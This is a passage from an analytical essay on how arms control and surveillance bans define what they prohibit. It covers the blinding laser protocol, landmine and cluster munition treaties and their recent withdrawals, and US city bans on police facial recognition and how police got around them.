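This reading of "incidental" seems right, but it doesn't make the attack illegal. The exemption matters only if the protocol would otherwise ban the weapon, and the protocol bans only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision. The ban therefore doesn't cover a laser built to blind people only through binoculars. Even the duty to take precautions refers only to unenhanced vision. Arkin concluded that, by the letter of the law, the protocol bans only lasers used against the naked eye.

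Opponents of such a weapon can still point out that several states declared in Vienna that they interpreted the protocol as banning blinding as a method of warfare. They can also argue that the older rule against unnecessary suffering still applies, though the US Army's lawyers had rejected that argument in 1988. A more practical objection is that a laser strong enough to blind someone through binoculars will usually blind the naked eye at closer range, so its makers may struggle to show that they designed it only for use against optics.

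### Why distance matters

A dazzler is a laser meant to blind people temporarily or overwhelm a camera. Whether it causes permanent injury depends on how much light enters the eye. According to the Army memorandum, the eye focuses visible and near-infrared laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating it about 100,000 times. A strong exposure burns the retina and makes it bleed. A weaker one leaves a smaller burn, and exposure below the threshold for burning causes only glare.

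A laser beam spreads as it travels. Far from the source, its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance:

intensity ∝ 1 / distance²

Someone 100 metres from a laser receives about 100 times as much light on each square centimetre as someone a kilometre away, and haze increases the difference. A laser that dazzles the distant person could burn the nearer one's retina. Binoculars have a similar effect to moving closer. A common pair with sevenfold magnification and 50-millimetre lenses puts about 50 times as much light through the pupil, which makes the beam dangerous at about seven times the distance.

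These calculations fit the ranges that Doswald-Beck gives for the battlefield lasers of the early 1990s. Those also meant to disable sensors could permanently blind the naked eye from at least several hundred metres, perhaps a kilometre, and a person using optics from several kilometres. She complained that articles about such weapons often mentioned only dazzling. She argued that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. That may not be true of very weak lasers, and Human Rights Watch reported that experts disagreed about whether anyone could build a weapon that only dazzled.

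Under a design test, two identical lasers could have different legal status if one manufacturer designed its laser to dazzle at a kilometre and the other to blind at 100 metres. An inspector would have to rely on manuals, training and the manufacturer's account to tell them apart, so the design test would resemble a purpose test. Human Rights Watch conceded that some rangefinders differed little from laser weapons in their technical specifications, and proposed to distinguish them by "function, mission, and intent".

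An effect test would cover these weapons but also the rangefinders that every modern army uses. A threshold test could limit how much light a weapon delivers at a given distance. Nobody in Vienna proposed technical limits, and the ICRC thought negotiating them would take too long.

### The American and Chinese laser weapons of 1995

Two weapons were close to production when the negotiators met. One, the American Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on an M16 rifle, and the Army said it could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995, the day before Perry announced his new policy, the government approved a contract for 50 prototypes, the first step towards buying about 2,500. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded the policy to protect this system, which officials described as a weapon against optics.

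The Pentagon instead announced on 12 October that it had cancelled the programme. Perry's spokesman said the secretary wanted to take the lead by "swearing off" lasers intentionally designed to blind people. The United States had always denied that this was the weapon's purpose, so the wording of the protocol did not clearly require the cancellation.

But states gave up little by agreeing to the ban. A senior Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding, and Human Rights Watch had concluded that such lasers had very limited military use. In a message to the Senate, published in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), President Bill Clinton said that American forces did not need them. Armies wanted blinding lasers less than they wanted most weapons, though some campaigners hold up the protocol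 as a model for banning other weapons in advance.

The other weapon was the Portable Laser Disturber, made by the Chinese company Norinco. Its sales leaflet advertised the ability "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant", which made it a much clearer case than the American rifle. Norinco showed it at an arms fair in the Philippines in 1995. Doswald-Beck reported a year later that there were indications the company had withdrawn it from the market.

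China's interest in such weapons continued. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons*, the official military newspaper, PLA Daily, later reported that China had been "updating its home-made blinding laser weapons". Another state-run newspaper, Global Times, showed four models, including a "Laser Dazzler Weapon" and two "Blinding Laser Weapons". An American official worried that the weapons violated the protocol.

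These reports are good evidence that China had portable laser weapons, but they do not show that the weapons were designed to cause permanent blindness. PLA Daily said the weapons could blind targets at short distances or damage laser and night-vision equipment, and an American analyst, Rick Fisher, called them dazzlers. Even if they were designed to blind permanently, issuing them to Chinese troops would not break the protocol, because the negotiators had dropped the ban on production. China would break it only by using the weapons in an armed conflict or transferring them.

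### Dazzlers in Somalia and Iraq

American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, before the protocol existed. Their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle anyone with the lasers. Marines instead shone one on the chest of a man in a hostile crowd, and people backed away.

Troops at checkpoints in Iraq used laser dazzlers to warn the drivers of oncoming cars. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) explains that the committee considered this legal because it read the protocol as banning only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. On this reading, dazzlers fall outside the ban because they are not designed to blind permanently. The committee noted that virtually any laser can injure an eye in the right circumstances, and said the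 negotiators had kept the ban narrow to protect military personnel from liability.

The case for these devices is that soldiers at a checkpoint might otherwise shoot the driver. The US military also says it reviews the legality of every such device before fielding it (Friis 2023, *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook*). But a soldier who keeps the beam on the driver of an approaching car may deliver a dangerous dose, because the device is meant for long range and the car keeps getting closer. Here the duty to take precautions matters more than the ban.

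### Ukrainian claims from Donbas

Ukraine has reported injuries that seem closer to what the negotiators feared. In July 2016 three border guards suffered eye injuries while watching territory held by Russian-backed forces near the town of Marinka. A Ukrainian spokesman said those using monoculars had an injury to one eye, while the one using binoculars had burns in both. He thought the beam came from about a kilometre away. By mid-2018 Ukraine had counted at least six injured servicemen, according to a Kyiv Post report republished by DSIAC as *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas* (2018).

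In October 2018, another border guard saw a yellow flash through his binoculars. Doctors diagnosed a laser injury to the retina, and he lost 80 percent of the function of his right eye, according to *Blinding weapons* (2018), a page on LaserPointerSafety.com. Ukraine called this the seventh such case and said five of the earlier victims had almost fully recovered their sight.

The pattern of injuries supports Ukraine's claim that lasers caused them, but the reports come from one side in a war, and no outside body is known to have confirmed who fired or with what device. An ordinary rangefinder could also have injured someone looking through binoculars. Evidence from the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s is similarly uncertain. A CIA document attributes more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties to Iraqi lasers, but the document's origin is hard to establish, and the lasers may have been rangefinders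 on tanks.

Russian-backed forces may not have broken the protocol even if they deliberately aimed at the Ukrainians' eyes. The injured men described in most detail were using optics, several had damage to only one eye, and most of the earlier victims recovered. Each of these facts corresponds to a limit in the protocol's text. Ukraine nevertheless cited the protocol when it complained to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe about later incidents near Stanytsia Luhanska. Ukrinform's *Ukraine at OSCE* reports that a Ukrainian commander suspected a portable Russian device for countering optics, the kind of system the American delegation had wanted to leave out of the ban.

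### Incidents at sea and in the air

Many other reports concern ships and aircraft in peacetime. In 2018 the Pentagon said a Chinese laser had caused minor eye injuries to two American pilots near Djibouti, according to TWZ's *German surveillance plane targeted by Chinese warship's laser in Red Sea*. In 2022 Australia accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at one of its patrol aircraft. China denied a similar American accusation in 2020, according to Forces News.

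On 6 February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship twice shone a green laser at the Philippine vessel BRP Malapascua near Second Thomas Shoal, in the disputed South China Sea. The Philippine Coast Guard said the light temporarily blinded crew members (Hong Kong Free Press' *Philippine coast guard accuses Chinese ship of using laser light* (2023)). The evidence for the laser is fairly good, because the Philippine Coast Guard identified the ship and released a photograph. There is no evidence of permanent injury. In September 2024 a Chinese navy boat reportedly aimed a laser three times at a Philippine fisheries aircraft (*Chinese warship shoots laser at BFAR aircraft* (2024)).

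European governments made similar complaints in 2025. Germany summoned China's ambassador in July after a Chinese warship aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the laser was a weapon or a guidance system. Because the aircraft returned safely and later flew again, The Maritime Executive's *Before Houthi Attack, China's Navy Lasered a Surveillance Plane Off Yemen* infers that the beam probably dazzled the pilots briefly and left the plane's sensors intact.

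In November the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots who were tracking the ship, according to the Royal Navy (2025). TWZ's *Russian Spy Ship Targets Royal Air Force Jets With Laser* (2025) notes that the type of laser is again unknown.

The protocol is much narrower than Friis claims, which is that it outlaws any use of lasers to permanently blind personnel. It probably doesn't apply to the laser confrontations, because they took place outside armed conflict between the countries involved and the reported injuries were minor or temporary, even though dazzling a pilot could cause a fatal crash.

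Dazzlers are spreading, partly because armies want cheap defences against drones. In May 2026, Russian forces at the port of Novorossiysk aimed blue beams, apparently from dazzlers, at a Ukrainian attack drone. The drone still hit its target, probably because it used thermal imaging, which blue light does not disrupt. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*, which analyses the footage, also reports that the US Navy has fitted dazzlers to eight destroyers, and that France, Russia, South Korea, Indonesia and Belarus have developed or fielded handheld versions within the past year.

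The protocol allows a soldier to blind a drone's camera with a handheld dazzler, but the soldier could just as easily point the device at a person. If that person lost their sight, other governments would have to work out what the device's makers had designed it to do, and the protocol provides no inspectors to help them. Austria had proposed that the parties at least consult each other about suspected violations, and India strongly supported the idea, but the conference ran out of time.

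## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans defined by design

The governments that banned blinding lasers in 1995 had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but they failed to agree on those. After two more sessions, they adopted an amended mines protocol in May 1996 that restricted anti-personnel mines, which target people rather than vehicles, but did not ban them. Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* reports that more than 30 governments already wanted a total ban. Canada led separate negotiations for one, and about 90 countries accepted the text of the Ottawa Convention on 18 September 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

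Both treaties define an anti-personnel mine with a design test, in almost the same words. The main difference is one adverb.

### What "primarily" lets through

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), covers mines "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors can't find. Soldiers may still lay other types by hand if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves on schedule, or if troops fence, mark and watch the minefield. No more than one in a thousand of these self-destructing mines may still work after 120 days. Goldblat doubted that these design changes would significantly reduce casualties, and noted that governments could delay them for years.

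The word "primarily" creates a gap for mines with two purposes. Suppose a company builds a mine to stop both trucks and infantry, and its documents describe trucks as the main target. The mine will kill anyone who steps on it, but the company can argue that it is not primarily designed to kill people. The negotiators of the laser ban had avoided this problem by including weapons for which blinding is only one function.

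Many governments rejected this reading of "primarily" when they joined. Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces their declarations. Austria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Israel and others declared that the word only clarifies the position of anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which are devices that set off a mine when somebody tries to lift or disarm it. In the Dutch government's view, the word "means only" that such a device doesn't turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one. These governments used interpretation to make the rule stricter, but each declaration commits only the government that made it.

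The Ottawa Convention removed "primarily" and put the substance of these declarations into the treaty. Its definition, in the text published by UNMAS, covers any mine designed to be exploded by a person but exempts anti-vehicle mines that have anti-handling devices. The convention bans using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, and helping anyone else do so. Members may keep a small number for training in mine detection and clearance, but they may not attach reservations to the treaty.

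The remaining exemption existed because, without anti-handling devices, enemy engineers could quickly lift an anti-tank minefield by hand. During the negotiations the United States tried to widen the exemption. Some of its weapons scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, and it wanted the anti-personnel mines to count as anti-handling devices for the anti-tank mines near them. It also wanted an exception for Korea. The other governments refused both requests, and the United States did not sign.

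### The dispute over sensitive fuses

An anti-vehicle mine that only goes off under the weight of a vehicle is fairly safe to walk over. But some anti-vehicle mines have more sensitive triggers, such as a tripwire, or a tilt rod that sticks up from the ground and fires the mine when something pushes it over. A farmer walking through long grass could set off either one.

Campaigners, the ICRC and many members of the convention argue that an anti-vehicle mine that a person can set off by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. This in substance defines a mine by its effect. A few members, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, have held that the convention doesn't apply to anti-vehicle mines at all. They define a mine by the target its designers intended.

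The text partly supports both readings. "Designed to be exploded by" a person favours the narrower one, since the designers of a tilt rod meant it for vehicles. But under the exemption, anti-vehicle mines only avoid counting as anti-personnel mines "as a result of being so equipped", meaning equipped with anti-handling devices. That phrase would make little sense if anti-vehicle mines could never fall under the definition for any other reason. The convention also limits anti-handling devices to those that react when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it, so a device that reacts to an accidental touch is not exempt. The broader reading seems better, but the members have never agreed on it, and armies can keep mines with sensitive fuses while claiming to comply.

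### One mine, two triggers

A directional mine, such as the American Claymore, stands above the ground and fires metal fragments in one direction. A soldier can set it off from a distance by pressing a switch when the enemy appears. The soldier can also stretch a tripwire across a path, so that the next person to walk into it sets off the mine. The explosive and the fragments are the same in both cases, but the treaties treat them differently:

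| How it fires | 1996 protocol | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier presses a switch | Not a mine but an "other device", legal under general rules on protecting civilians | Not an anti-personnel mine, so legal |
| A person walks into a tripwire | An anti-personnel mine, legal without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit stays close and keeps civilians out | An anti-personnel mine, so banned |

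Distinguishing mines set off by their victims from devices detonated by a soldier makes sense in terms of harm. The ICRC calls anti-personnel mines "victim" actuated because the person who steps on the mine or disturbs the wire sets it off. A soldier with a switch can see whether the person approaching is a child, and the device becomes much less dangerous when the soldier leaves.

But the treaty's test refers to design, and Finland's case shows how little the design changes between the two uses. After Finland joined the Ottawa Convention in 2012, it replaced its mines partly with "directed fragmentation charges", according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). These were legal as long as soldiers fired them on command. When Finland left the convention in January 2026, it had no anti-personnel mines to train with, so it used these charges. The Finnish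 Defence Forces said the charges "can function as mines and are already in service", according to StratPost's *Finland Plans Landmines After Ottawa-Ban Exit* (2026). A few weeks later, *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (Rabechault, 2026) described a conscript stretching a thin blue wire between two pine trees, with the other end attached to a hidden mine about 20 metres away.

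There is no sign that Finland used tripwires while it was a member, but its charges show that a design test can leave a government with a weapon that a soldier could convert to the banned use in minutes. Canada's statute adds a purpose test to the design test. According to the text published by the Department of Justice, it covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. This rules out an argument a lawyer might otherwise make, that a charge built for a switch stays legal after a soldier adds a tripwire because nobody designed it that way.

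### The cluster munitions convention

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. These strike a wide area indiscriminately, and many fail to explode on impact. The duds can kill people for years, as landmines do.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in May 2008, bans munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes a few types outright, such as those that release smoke or flares. It also excludes any weapon that meets all of five conditions:

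- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it doesn't hit anything
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. It releases two heavy submunitions, which descend slowly while their sensors search the ground for a vehicle. Each submunition fires at a vehicle if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. BONUS, a shell developed in France and Sweden, works similarly.

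A weapon must meet all the conditions to be exempt. The American CBU-105 bomb also has target sensors and self-destruct mechanisms, but the convention bans it because it releases 40 warheads that weigh less than four kilograms each. A limit on numbers alone would have exempted a British helicopter rocket that carried nine bomblets, which weighed little more than a kilogram each and had no target sensors.

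Supporters argue that the conditions are based on the harm cluster munitions cause. The sensors and the limits on number and weight prevent a weapon from covering a wide area. The two electronic safeguards reduce the number of live duds, and the convention requires both because one is not reliable enough. In 2006 Israel fired M85 bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms into southern Lebanon. Clearance teams found that roughly one in ten had failed to explode, although tests had suggested about one in a hundred would. That experience helped discredit proposals to exempt weapons solely because they rarely failed in tests.

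Critics object that the conditions also fit weapons that a few rich countries were already making. Germany, France and Sweden took part in the negotiations and kept their sensor-guided shells, while an army that could only afford simple cluster bombs had to give up cluster munitions entirely. Critics could also argue that a sensor that recognises a vehicle may not distinguish a tank from a bus.

Both arguments can be right. Producers probably did protect their own weapons, but those weapons lack the features that make ordinary cluster bombs so dangerous to civilians. The exception doesn't seem to have grown. Nobody is known to have used it to bring back a weapon that covers a wide area, which would be difficult and expensive with nine or fewer heavy submunitions, each designed to find and hit a single target. If the drafters hoped to attract advanced producers in general, they had limited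 success, since China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States all stayed out.

### Use, production and stockpiles

The campaigns behind the two bans publish yearly surveys of how well the bans are working. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 94 members of the mine treaty have together destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions.

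The record on use is better for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), which summarises the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, reports no confirmed use by any of the convention's members since May 2008. The convention now has 112 full members. The countries that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were all outside it: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Of those casualties, 927 were in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

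Production also continues outside the convention. Human Rights Watch lists evidence of it in nine countries, including Poland, Romania and Israel. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). But in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

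The Ottawa Convention has 162 members. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor 2026 found new use of anti-personnel mines by Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. Of the five governments, only Ukraine's belongs to the convention.

Mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. This was 10 percent more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But casualties are a poor measure of whether members obey the ban. Myanmar, which never joined, had the most casualties. Syria's total rose by more than half, largely because civilians returned home after the Assad government fell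 and came across old explosives.

Several countries that have not joined the Ottawa Convention belong to the more permissive 1996 protocol, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Membership has not restrained Russia much. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes Russian forces adapting commercial drones to scatter anti-personnel mines around Kherson, where the mines killed dozens of civilians.

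### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either ban. Its withdrawal from the cluster convention took effect on 6 March 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). The government argued that it needed every available means of deterring Russia. Less than two weeks after the withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland soon said it planned to leave too.

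The Ottawa Convention requires six months' notice to withdraw. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December 2025, as Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Finland based its decision on its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" and promised to keep supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Its parliament had approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, called mines a defensive weapon well suited to Finnish terrain (Counter-IED Report, *Finland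 exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*).

The states that left the mine ban treaty are now rebuilding the mine capacity they gave up. Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours, according to a news item carried by Demining EOD Tech's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. In October 2026, Newdick reported in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland was moving to restart domestic production. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported that Poland and Finland planned for millions of mines between them. Lithuania has also planned production, partly to supply Ukraine (Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*).

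All five countries still belong to the 1996 protocol, which restricts how they can lay mines. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineering, told Rabechault that he would "rather not have" mines that neutralise themselves after three or four months, because a war can last longer. Under the protocol, Finnish troops who lay longer-lasting mines by hand will generally have to fence, mark and monitor them.

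Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the Ottawa Convention keeps a member bound until the war ends if it is at war when its six months' notice runs out. On 21 July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations during its war with Russia. It argued that it could not stay bound while Russia, which never joined, used mines without limit. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Monitor call the suspension unlawful, because the treaty has no procedure for suspension and its bans apply in wartime. Several members have sent objections to the United Nations. Landmine Monitor also records American transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although the convention forbids members to acquire them.

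The objectors have the better legal argument. The drafters foresaw that a government might want to leave during a war and specifically prevented it, and a suspension would give Ukraine the same freedom as leaving. But the other members seem unable to do more than object.

### Did the tight definition push countries out?

A government that wants a banned weapon can violate the ban, reinterpret it or leave. If the wording makes reinterpretation implausible, the other two options should become more attractive. This fits the history of tear gas, where Britain wanted to use CS tear gas and declared in 1970 that it was a kind of smoke, while remaining in the Geneva Protocol. Finland could not plausibly claim that a buried mine that explodes underfoot was not an antipersonnel mine. The five governments that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention did not dispute what it prohibited. Even Ukraine tried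 to suspend the convention rather than reinterpret it.

This comparison is suggestive at best, because the governments faced very different threats. Britain in 1970 was not preparing for an invasion. The convention's definition had been the same since 1997, and no country left until after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in 2022. Norway also borders Russia and is bound by the same definition, but it stayed, so the definition can't explain why others left.

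It is also unclear whether looser wording would have kept these countries in. The Ottawa Convention allowed command-fired charges and modern anti-tank mines, and Finland had bought both but still wanted anti-personnel mines. Lithuania could have bought sensor-guided shells like the SMArt 155 without leaving the cluster convention. All five countries have stayed in the 1996 protocol, but that treaty lets them have the mines they want, so we can infer little from their membership about how they would react to a slightly weaker ban. An explicit exception for fenced minefields on a threatened border might have satisfied them, but it would also have allowed members to keep producing and stockpiling mines for that purpose.

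Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, offers another explanation. She said Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention had already affected the mine treaty, and warned of a "wider domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition (2025)). The order of events fits her account, although neighbours with the same fear of Russia might have acted together anyway.

The tight definition probably affected how these governments abandoned the ban more than whether they did. Because they left openly, they had to give notice and defend their decision in public, which a quiet reinterpretation would have avoided. Finland also had to start again from nothing, because it had destroyed more than one million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. Mikkonen told Rabechault that with 162 states still in the treaty, there were not enough foreign sellers to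 meet Finland's needs. The first new Finnish mines are due in 2027, more than a year after the country became free to use them.

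## Bans on police facial recognition in American cities

In June 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database of photographs. At least 16 more municipalities, including Oakland and Boston, followed within three years, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Each ban applies only to the government that passed it. Neighbouring police forces, state agencies and private companies can still use the software, so an officer in a city with a ban can often find someone else who can legally run a search.

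### What San Francisco banned

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) defines face recognition technology as any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. The definition depends on what a product does, so its name and the city's reason for buying it make no difference.

The ban binds every city official, department, board and commission, but it doesn't cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff, but not the police department, can also exempt their investigations and prosecutions by certifying that they need a particular technology and explaining how the rules would obstruct their work. If they think the explanation itself would obstruct that work, they can declare so instead of giving it.

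San Francisco's ban says city departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it. Without the clause on information, the city's police could have asked another force to run a search and then used the result. The supervisors made one exception to this clause, for departments that receive such information unintentionally, did not ask for it, and log it in their annual surveillance reports.

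### The amendment for built-in face recognition

The ban on obtaining and retaining the technology was too broad. Many phones can unlock by recognising their owner's face, so a building inspector who carried such a phone for work put the city in breach even if face unlocking was switched off.

In December 2019 the supervisors voted unanimously to relax the rule on possessing face recognition, which had covered harmless cases, while keeping the rule on using it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) lets a department keep a product with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed it as standard, the department needs the product for other essential work and did not acquire it for face recognition, the feature cannot be deleted, and nobody uses it. Before buying such a product, officials must also state in writing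 that it isn't available without the feature.

The amendment also changed the clause on information, which now covers information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, the clause no longer covers a search that another police force runs on its own software. The supervisors probably did not intend this. A department would rarely receive results from its own software by accident, so the exception for unsolicited information would almost never apply. The police did not adopt the literal reading either. In January 2021, a year after the amendment took effect, the department told officers in a bulletin that the ban applied to information from "city or non-city entities", according to the San Francisco Police Department (2023).

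### Asking the neighbours to search

Reporters noticed early that local bans might not stop police facial recognition searches. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans. A Washington Post investigation by MacMillan (May 2024) documented how officers in two large cities got around the bans there.

San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The department's own report lists four requests by two officers, probably because one request covered two crimes. Three went to a "fusion center", where state and local agencies share intelligence, and one to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The first officer made requests in May 2020, ten months after the ordinance took effect but before the department had held any training on it. The second officer asked in June 2021,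 five months after the bulletin, while looking for the suspect in a stabbing. A colleague later recognised the suspect from an ordinary police alert.

Austin's police received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI, a service with billions of photographs collected from social media and other websites. Austin officers had explicitly asked for a search in at least six cases, and in at least seven others it was unclear whether they had. One Austin detective wrote to a Leander officer that the robbery unit had recommended contacting him. Another replied to a set of photographs with "That's him! Thank you very much".

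Austin's council had tried to prevent this with a 2020 resolution that also covers "information obtained" from the technology and requires the police to get the city manager's approval in an emergency. Neither department argued that the searches were legal. San Francisco's spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, said the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Austin's spokeswoman said nobody had authorised the searches there either, and promised a review.

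San Francisco police may also have obtained facial recognition matches without asking for them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police commonly sent other forces "be on the lookout" fliers with pictures of suspects, knowing that someone might run the pictures through facial recognition and send back a name. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but Mike Sena, the head of the regional fusion center, confirmed that his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match. If Boudin is right, the police were using the exception for unsolicited information to get results they wanted.

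### New Orleans

For years New Orleans officials denied that their police used facial recognition. In November 2020 the city told the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, in response to a records request that the police department "does not employ facial recognition software". The department owned none, but its detectives had been sending requests to the state police, and it also had access through the FBI. The city council passed a ban in December, The Lens reported in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). The ban let the city use facial recognition evidence only if its officials had not produced it, asked for it or known that someone else was producing it. This exception was narrower than San Francisco's because it excluded searches that officials knew about but had not requested.

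The ban lasted about nineteen months. By July 2022 killings had reached levels last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina, and the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Two weeks later it added limits. The original proposal required a judge's approval for each search, but the council dropped the requirement after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)). The police still had to report their searches to the council every quarter.

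The 2022 rules were written for cases in which a detective sent a still picture of a suspect to a state-run center, where two examiners had to agree on any match. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers had been using a different system since early 2023. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. About 200 of them can recognise faces. When one of these cameras detected somebody on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

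The council had forbidden police to use facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public, which fairly describes this system. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The department included none of these cases in its reports to the council.

Jason Williams, who had championed the 2020 ban as a councilman and was now the district attorney, argued that a tip from Lagarde was no different from a call by a resident who sees a crime through her window. The police neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Project NOLA. But unlike that resident, Lagarde had a database of more than 30,000 faces, and the police often went to him for help. In one case a detective gave him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde found better footage, used facial recognition to get a possible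 name and, once the police had a warrant, put the man on the watch list. The cameras detected him a few days later. The detective's report credited Lagarde but did not mention facial recognition.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain questioned their legality and the Post began requesting records. She then asked the council to change the rules. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that one proposed ordinance would have authorised the police to keep using Project NOLA's live system. Its sponsor withdrew it in August, citing a new state law on immigration enforcement and the need for more study (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

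In December 2025 the alerts to city police were still off, but Lagarde said he continued to send police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. He also ran searches for state and federal agencies. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) quotes law professor Ryan Calo, who called the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid constitutional limits on tracking people. Kirkpatrick wants the city to build its own live system, but that plan has stalled, partly because opponents fear federal immigration officers would take it over.

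The cameras were still watching people across the city after the dispute ended, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* in August 2026. The next month New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, as Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*. That decision did not restrict the cameras, which belong to a private network that the city doesn't pay for.

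### Virginia's repeal and San Francisco's survival

Virginia openly ended its ban. The state prohibited local police from using facial recognition in 2021, and a year later its legislators decided to lift the prohibition from July 2022, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). In 2025 the Post still counted Virginia among four states that bar police from live facial recognition. The state therefore allowed searches after a crime but kept a bright line against tracking people in real time, a use that European law also treats separately.

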